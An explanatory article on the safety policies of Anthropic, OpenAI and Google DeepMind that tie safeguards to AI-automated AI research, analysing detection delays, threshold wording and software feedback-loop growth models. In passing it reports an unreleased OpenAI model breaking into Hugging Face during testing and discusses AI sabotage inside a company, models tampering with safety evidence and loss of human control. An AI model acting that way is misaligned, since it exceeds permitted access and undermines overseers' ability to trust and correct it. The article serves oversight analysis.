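# Can safety triggers tied to AI-automated AI research fire before a self-improvement feedback loop begins?

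## What the triggers are meant to prevent

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety policies that state what they will do if their systems become dangerous in particular ways. Under some of these promises, the company will add protections or stop once AI systems speed up the development of better AI by a stated amount. These promises are meant to address the risk of a feedback loop, in which better AI makes research faster and faster research makes better AI. Whether such a promise helps depends mostly on timing. The company has to notice that its research has sped up, agree that it has, and get the protections working, while the research may keep getting faster.

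### If-then commitments

Promises of this kind are if-then commitments to apply stated safeguards, or halt, if an AI system reaches a stated capability or effect. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the approach, gives a worked example from chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model whose advice would give a would-be attacker a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model reaches this point, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so closely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer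 that cannot do this should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy.

Nobody can test for that capability directly, because doing so would involve building the weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and can act when the results suggest that the capability is close, which leaves a safety margin. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that voluntary promises alone are unlikely to keep the risks low, and that the science behind the tests is very young.

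In the weapons example, though, a model's expertise in pathogens does not itself speed up the development of the next dangerous model. If the safeguards are late, the developer can withhold the model from the public until they are finished.

### Why AI research is a different kind of threshold

An AI research trigger is the "if" in a promise about AI doing or speeding up AI research. It differs from other triggers because faster AI research changes when every other threshold is reached. The table of dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic writes that automated research alone could speed up AI progress to the point where all the other listed threats "develop very quickly". OpenAI similarly warns in its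 *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself, could emerge too fast for the company's existing oversight to catch them.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI able to help design a new pathogen is three years away at the current pace, and that good protections against its misuse take two years to build. A developer who starts now has a year to spare. But if automated research immediately doubles the pace of AI progress and the protections still take two years, that AI will arrive in eighteen months, six months before the protections are ready.

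Withholding a model from the public does not help much here either. The loop runs on internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before a public release or without one. An unreleased model can still write code and run experiments for its successor.

### From assistance to full automation

The loop begins with AI assistance, when a researcher decides what to try and the AI system saves time by completing code, explaining errors or drafting tests. With partial automation, the researcher describes a task in a few sentences, and the system writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. One person can then supervise many such agents at once, and the slow parts become choosing experiments, judging results and waiting for computers. Under full automation, AI systems find a problem, plan the work, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without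 human involvement. At every stage, the company uses its improved model in its own research. The model takes over a larger share of that work, so the next model arrives sooner than it otherwise would.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has made this progression into a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Anthropic used the scale in September 2026 to rate its own research, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. Its model Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI either collaborated with people or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic based these ratings on its own records,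 but they indicate that its research is well into partial automation and quickly becoming more automated.

The last step is the largest, because it removes the limit on the number of researchers. Tom Davidson, who studies this scenario at the research nonprofit Forethought, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. According to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company with enough computing power to train an automated researcher could also run a great many copies of it.

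### Productivity, progress and self-sustaining loops

A figure such as 26% is a share of tasks and does not measure how much faster anything goes. People also often confuse the several things that "faster" can mean.

Research productivity is how much research work a person or team gets done. The rate of progress is how much AI capabilities improve in a year, compared with a baseline period. Doubling research productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, because experiments still have to wait for computers, people still have to review results, and researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Some progress also comes from buying more hardware, which a more productive research team does not speed up.

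Anthropic warns against the confusion in a footnote, using the example of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years of progress into one, so effective compute has to grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

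In this example, if AI doubles the pace of algorithmic improvement and the supply of computers grows as before, the year brings 3 × 9 = 27-fold growth. That is a year and a half of baseline progress, not the two years needed for a doubling. Reaching 81-fold growth with the same hardware would take a 27-fold gain in algorithms, three times the normal pace. A company could therefore double its algorithmic progress and still be below a trigger set at doubled overall progress. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) also puts the danger line for software progress at a tripling, measured against 2020–23, and treats a doubling as the warning sign at which a company should already pause unless it has strong protections. Terms like "doubling" can be ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) clarified its own definition in April after readers commented on the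 wording.

A self-sustaining loop is a further step, in which progress keeps getting faster with no added people or hardware. If AI tools double the pace of progress and it then holds steady, that is a one-off speed-up. It may be dangerous, since every other threshold arrives in half the time, but a company can plan around a steady pace. In a self-sustaining loop, the doubling leads to a tripling and beyond, because each improvement in AI adds more research power than is needed to find the next one. Whether real AI research behaves like this is an open question, and measuring a doubling would not settle it. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* describes a share-offering document in which Anthropic made a related distinction. The company expected that it might "soon" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, but said it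 did not yet have a system able to design, train and improve its own successors repeatedly.

### Software and chips

Effective compute depends on the amount of computation used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, and AI could feed back into either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. Together, the two raise effective compute more than tenfold a year.

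In a feedback loop that depends on better hardware, AI may help to design a chip, but somebody must then manufacture it, build the data centre and find the electricity. A software-only loop needs none of this, because AI improves itself through better algorithms and training methods, with no growth in computer hardware. Warning matters most for this kind of loop, since it could run in existing data centres. Forethought points out that dependence on hardware has slowed AI companies, which have to wait for new chips or for investors' money. It has also helped rivals to monitor each other, because a company can roughly observe how much hardware another has, while algorithms are much harder to see from outside.

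Limited hardware may still stop a software-only loop, because even a million automated researchers would mostly wait if they had no computing power to run their experiments. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a startup that builds training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer that automating the research effort would be useful but would not by itself drive enormous progress. Davidson, who takes the loop seriously, called limited computing power the strongest objection to it, but replied that capable AI might find ways to get more out of each experiment. Neither position settles how long the loop would run or how fast AI would improve during it, both of which affect how much warning a trigger can give.

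### Origins of the idea

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He favoured building the machine, and opened the essay by claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

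OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) assigns AI that can conduct AI research fully autonomously to its highest risk level. The reason, given in a footnote, is that a system that improves itself becomes more capable of further improvements, which could lead to a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for the company to anticipate and react to.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Hastings-Woodhouse cites, thinks a runaway process is possible, but that AI will more likely become useful to AI research gradually. Gradual progress would leave people time to step in.

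### The response against the clock

OpenAI's worry about gains that outrun the response comes down to an inequality. A trigger works in time only if

> detection time + decision time + safeguard lead time < warning interval

The warning interval is the time from when the trigger's condition becomes true to when AI systems carry out AI research without needing people. Everything on the left has to happen within that interval.

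Detection time lasts until someone has measured that the condition holds, so its length depends on the evidence used. A lagging indicator, such as a steeper trend in test scores, appears only after the faster research has happened. A leading indicator, such as the share of research tasks that AI can do, appears before finished models start improving faster, but it is a less certain guide to the size of the speedup. Forethought recommends watching both, because in a sudden acceleration the pace of software progress would go from double to triple in little time, and a company that waited to observe the doubling would have almost no warning.

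Decision time is how long the company takes to accept the measurement and act on it. Faster research does little to shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that human thought and institutional schedules do not speed up along with technology. They cite the American regulator, which met to consider emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice.

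Safeguard lead time is the time needed to design, build and check the protections that the trigger calls for. To use invented figures again, if detection takes four months, the decision one month and the safeguards nine, the total is fourteen months. A twelve-month warning interval would then be too short, even if the decision took only a week.

A company can make it easier to respond in time by setting the trigger lower, which lengthens the warning interval, or by starting to build protections before the trigger fires. It can also halt its research when the trigger fires. If the research really stops, only detection and decision have to fit within the warning interval, but the halt doesn't slow competitors.

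A trigger can be said to have "fired" when its condition becomes true, when somebody measures it, or when the company declares it. Detection time is the delay between the first and second of these events, and decision time is the delay between the second and third. The difference matters because the duties in a policy usually depend on the declaration. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the threshold counts as met if the company determines that it is. The policy also lets the company act on a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes, so a declaration could in principle come before the condition is true.

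Events in November 2026 showed the gap in practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration then under way. METR's figure does not prove that the condition in Anthropic's policy was already met, because the policy requires a doubling relative to progress without significant help from AI, not relative to the previous year. But outsiders had measured a large acceleration before Anthropic made any declaration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*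 (2026) includes a statement from the same day by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that a report on where the company stood against its policy would follow in the coming weeks. Anthropic declared its threshold met later that month.

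## What each company's trigger says and requires

The wording of a trigger determines what a company has to measure and how much it has to do once the trigger is met. Anthropic introduced its first AI research trigger in October 2024 and reworded it in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026. In November 2026, it declared that the July version had been met. OpenAI has kept the same text since April 2025, but said in August 2026 that it would write a new one.

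### Anthropic's early thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. It had no threshold specifically for AI research. The closest was for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources without human help. Version 2.0, from October 2024, turned that threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its preparations, but would no longer have to move to a higher safety level automatically.

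The same version added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. According to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic worried that such AI could bring rapid, unpredictable advances and outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks. Anthropic also thought the threshold might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

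In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold into two levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. It reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. Anthropic said it wanted to clarify which thresholds called for protections beyond ASL-3.

AI R&D-4 was a leading indicator, because a model could pass it before the company's research sped up at all. It required the ASL-3 security standard and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explains how the company has reduced them. AI R&D-5 concerned the pace of research itself, so it was closer to a lagging indicator. It required at least ASL-4 security, but Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined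 until it knew more about the models that would need them.

In these versions, Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were ready. For ASL-3, it had to put the safeguards in place and check that a model that had passed a threshold did not need stricter ones before deploying or even storing that model.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, AI R&D-4, but added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its precautions did not rest on this judgement alone. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 assessment, it replaced the whole policy.

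### Anthropic's current threshold

Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold. For the acceleration threshold, it used the phrase "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, from April 2026.

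Version 3.4 has applied since 8 July 2026. Its threshold formally covers automated research in any field, such as energy, robotics or weapons, where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it thinks is easier to assess and better suited to what AI systems currently do well. It will consider the threshold met if either of two conditions holds.

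The replacement route requires Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), AI that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would qualify. Because the models only need to be able to do the work, this is formally a leading indicator, but it leads by very little because the condition is itself close to full automation.

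For the acceleration route to apply, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress of aggregate AI capabilities, and it must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

The doubling has to hold against both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. If a capabilities index would rise 10 points a year without significant AI contributions, and its fastest sustained rate without them was 14 points a year, it would have to rise 28 points a year, twice the higher rate.

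This route can work as either a leading or a lagging indicator, because both expected and observed doublings count. In November, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, according to the amended share-offering document quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

### The 9-fold and 81-fold example

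In Anthropic's footnote example, effective compute grows 9-fold in a baseline year, with threefold growth from computation and threefold from algorithms. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year. In general, doubling the rate of progress squares the annual growth factor, from *g* to *g*².

The gap is much smaller over shorter periods. In three months, effective compute would grow about 1.7-fold at the baseline rate (the fourth root of 9) and 3-fold at the doubled rate (the fourth root of 81). A company watching for a doubling of the rate from one quarter to the next has to distinguish 1.7-fold growth from 3-fold growth, and real capabilities are harder to measure than effective compute.

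The rest of the definition excludes faster progress that comes from extra hardware. If a company bought 27 times as much computing power in a year, and its algorithms improved threefold as usual, effective compute would grow 27 × 3 = 81-fold. Progress would have doubled, but the extra hardware would explain it, so the threshold would not be met.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that AI's help would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose that easy improvements have run out, and effective compute would grow only 3-fold a year without AI but still grows 9-fold with it. AI has doubled the pace, since 9-fold growth would otherwise take two years, but overall progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic reasoned that progress might well continue at a steady pace if the slowdown kept cancelling out AI's help. The threshold is meant to catch the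 start of dramatic self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This is a reasonable way to define a self-sustaining loop, but it makes the trigger less sensitive to growing dependence on AI. In the example, AI could account for half of all progress without firing the trigger. If the other causes of the slowdown then eased, the pace could rise quickly.

### What Anthropic promises in response

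Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has set out two lists of measures for each threshold: plans the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

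For automated research, Anthropic's own plans include "moonshot" security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will examine its models for harmful tendencies, partly by studying their internal workings, and build an internal team that is better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its public bug bounty programme. It will publish the results in its regular Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

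Most of this does not depend on the trigger being met. Anthropic says the list summarizes commitments made elsewhere and adds no new plans, and it had already launched the moonshot projects by April 2026. Many of the items come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals that the company grades itself against but does not treat as binding.

A declaration does affect outside scrutiny. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". If a Risk Report covers such a model and its public version omits important information, outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version and publish their views. This makes it harder for Anthropic to be the only judge of its own safety but does not require the company to stop anything.

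The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. By then, AI may be doing much of the research behind the argument, so the developer should consider whether its models have tampered with the evidence.

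### Anthropic's competitor clauses

An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will delay AI development for safety. Whether it delays depends on what other companies are doing.

Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty to delay also ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

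If strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but may continue in the meantime.

The appendix does not oblige Anthropic to delay in the case between these, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, although this is what worries people most about a race. Anthropic also has no duty to delay when it is unsure which case applies, because the duties require clear or strong evidence, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances too. If its decision to go ahead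 relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, it needs explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. This summary roughly matches the lead clause, although the clause can lapse before any competitor has released anything.

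### Did Anthropic loosen its thresholds?

Critics have accused Anthropic of weakening its promises as its models came closer to triggering them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other in future, though he credits it with admitting the change in advance. In a follow-up, he describes the new policy as a plan of action that Anthropic can revise whenever it likes, with little in it that binds the company. He also says it does not reflect his understanding of the risks, especially those from automated research.

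Complaints about weaker promises go back further. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of versions 1 and 2, objects that the original policy was meant to contain models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems, while the new one covered only security. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It explained that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was more that AI systems would carry out sabotage inside the company than that someone would steal the model.

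Anthropic gives several reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. In the policy, it cites a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what several developers do, so one company's restraint cannot keep it low. In the announcement, it adds that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Models clearly approached them, but the company often could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but more powerful models arrive before the trials finish. In such cases the company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting other companies or governments to act.

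Anthropic also cites slow government action in a political climate opposed to regulation, and says that some of the protections it once planned may be impossible for a single company. RAND calls its highest security level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to comply with, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

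*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Its author accepts that it was easy to think Anthropic had made a binding promise. The earlier wording matters when judging whether Anthropic broke its word, but much less when judging whether the policy became weaker.

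The critics' best evidence about the conditions themselves is that Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4, an early and fairly low threshold, two weeks after saying it could barely rule out having reached it. Some of the protection survives in a separate part of the policy on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which has the company describe the risk of sabotage in its Risk Reports. But the policy no longer has an early threshold for automated research. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

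The later edits are harder to judge. Version 3.1 ruled out a doubling of research productivity, the reading that would probably have come true first. Anthropic said on its website that this did not significantly change the substance, but the policy's change log describes "some substantive changes" to reflect the original intent better. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, then excluded cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week later, on 15 July, had already crossed the threshold.

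The timing of the edits fits the critics' account, but it also fits an innocent one, since a company discovers the gaps in a definition when it has to apply it. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later. The larger change was to what a company must do once it meets the threshold. A company without adequate safeguards was supposed to stop under version 2, but version 3 requires it to stop only in particular competitive conditions.

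### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

On paper, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a stronger response. It tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Until April 2025, self-improvement was part of a broader category called model autonomy. OpenAI separated it because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and might cause irreversible harm.

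Each category has two levels. A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This is a leading indicator because it measures help with research rather than the resulting progress.

The only safeguard OpenAI lists specifically for the High level of self-improvement is security that meets its High standard. A model at High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before it goes to outside users, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI says it may require a report on misalignment for a High model in any category. It presents the High level for self-improvement as a time to prepare, by which point the company should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security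 it will need at Critical.

A model reaches Critical when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two conditions is enough. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's model o1 to its successor o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must also continue "sustainably for several months".

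The last requirement prevents a false alarm from a single lucky breakthrough, but it takes time to satisfy. If "several" months means three, OpenAI would do about 13 weeks of research at five times the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator was met. That equals 65 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, or around three generations of models. To act early, OpenAI would therefore have to rely mainly on the leading indicator.

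A fivefold pace is also far above the doubling in Anthropic's policy. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9-fold growth a year, doubling the pace gives 81-fold growth a year, and a fivefold pace gives 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The two companies measure progress differently and start from different baselines, so these figures give only a rough idea of how far apart the thresholds are. OpenAI has no self-improvement level between High and Critical, and an acceleration that Anthropic would call dramatic could fall between the two.

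When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also generally requires a model at Critical to have safeguards sufficient to minimise the risk during development, so a written specification alone would not be enough to end the halt, even though the halt rule, taken literally, requires only that. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

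OpenAI, too, may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because OpenAI's halt applies by default and the company has to justify relaxing it, while Anthropic's delay applies only once the company has established that the competitive conditions are right.

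OpenAI's experience in cybersecurity gives some idea of how a Critical level works in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach Critical in that category and described the stronger safeguards under which the company would release it. Reaching that level led to more protections and a delay but did not end the project.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

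On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the document dates from December 2023 and that the company no longer thought it suited the systems it was building. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and the company had early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions both. Neither was a measured acceleration of AI research.

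OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November, but it has changed its practice in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes three stages for a model: research, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the company now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risks are acceptable. The review before internal use matters most for AI research triggers because a software-only loop would run on internally deployed models.

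OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act. It states that the company will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

In September, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI said the decision to go ahead should depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices". This goes further than its framework, in which the company's own leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

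On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on capability thresholds and prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the proposal would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers would first have to show that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. Shared thresholds would reduce the commercial disadvantage of being careful, a problem that both companies' exit clauses also try to address. But this is a proposal for the industry, and its thresholds concern how capable a model is, not how fast research is going.

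### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has two for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. This is a lagging indicator, and the framework does not quantify "substantially", so outsiders cannot say what speed would count. A model reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. This is a leading indicator. It resembles Anthropic's replacement route but requires the AI to match human costs more closely.

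Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below these levels. These are test results indicating that a model might reach the level before the next round of tests, which gives the company time to prepare a response. It recommends security at about RAND's SL3 for the acceleration level and SL4 for the automation level. It reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level, and in 2025 it extended this approach to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Like its competitors, it qualifies its commitments, saying that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

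Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each published a framework in February 2025. Amazon's has a threshold for AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Microsoft's includes AI research among the expert tasks the company watches for under "advanced autonomy". Meta's, which was its first, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but had no trigger for AI research.

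The table below compares the main triggers. The AI R&D-4 threshold is no longer in force, and the Google DeepMind rows follow the September 2025 edition.

| Trigger | Condition | Type of indicator | Response | Exit clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (March 2025 to February 2026) | AI can fully automate entry-level AI research | Leading | ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment risks; no training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Anthropic could revise the policy if competitors made no similar commitments |
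| Anthropic, version 3.4, replacement route | AI can substitute for all research staff at up to five times the cost | Leading, but close to full automation | Continue the company's safety plans; outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports; delay only in certain competitive conditions | No duty to delay without a clear lead or strong evidence that competitors are safe |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, acceleration route | Observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to more acceleration | Lagging if observed, leading if expected | Same as for the replacement route | Same as for the replacement route |
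| OpenAI, High | Effect equal to a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | Leading | Security at the High standard | OpenAI may lower requirements if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a generational improvement in one-fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Leading for the agent, lagging for the speed-up | Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards; safeguards during development | Same as for High |
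| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Lagging, with earlier alert thresholds | Security at about SL3; safety case review | Adoption may depend on other developers |
| Google DeepMind, automation level | AI can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Leading, with earlier alert thresholds | Security at about SL4; safety case review, including for large-scale internal use | Adoption may depend on other developers |

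## How fast a software-only loop could run

Anthropic's trigger requires the rate of progress to double, and the lagging indicator for OpenAI's Critical level requires it to rise fivefold. The time between those two points depends on how strongly better software speeds up further software research. Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its first building block, and most other estimates use some version of it.

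### The growth model

Let A stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of hardware. If a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many copies of a model, A has doubled. A change that makes each copy more capable counts as a doubling too, if it helps research as much as twice the copies would. The growth rate of A, its percentage increase per month, is then

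> growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here L is research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with labour. If λ were 1, twice the researchers would make twice the progress. In practice, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is normally lower. At λ = 0.6, twice the labour gives about 1.5 times the progress (2^0.6).

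The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. At β = 0.4, each doubling of A reduces the growth rate the same team can achieve by about 24%. Research in most fields gets harder in this way. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L grows with A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice the labour on the same chips. Putting A in place of L gives

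> growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

with a different constant. If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up as the software improves. The usual way to express this is the ratio r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. If r is exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop fizzles out.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, then r = 1.5. Research labour would have to rise by 59% to keep the growth rate steady through one doubling of A. The doubling itself supplies 100% more labour, so the next doubling arrives sooner. The growth rate scales with A^0.2, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. After five doublings, A is 32 times its starting level and the growth rate has doubled, since 32^0.2 = 2.

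| Pace of software progress | Level of software | Time elapsed if the first doubling takes one month | Time elapsed if the first doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2× | 32 | 3.9 months | 23 months |
| 4× | 1,024 | 5.8 months | 35 months |
| 8× | 32,768 | 6.8 months | 41 months |

The first doubling of the pace takes longer than all the later ones put together. In the quicker case, the formula implies infinitely fast progress after 7.7 months. That cannot happen, because any given hardware has some best possible program, and r must fall as software gets near it. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

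The starting speed matters as much as the exponents. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that AI software efficiency was doubling about every six months. They guessed that full automation would cut this to a month or two, because a company that can train a frontier model can probably also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But they also considered a slower start, in which the first automated researchers have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

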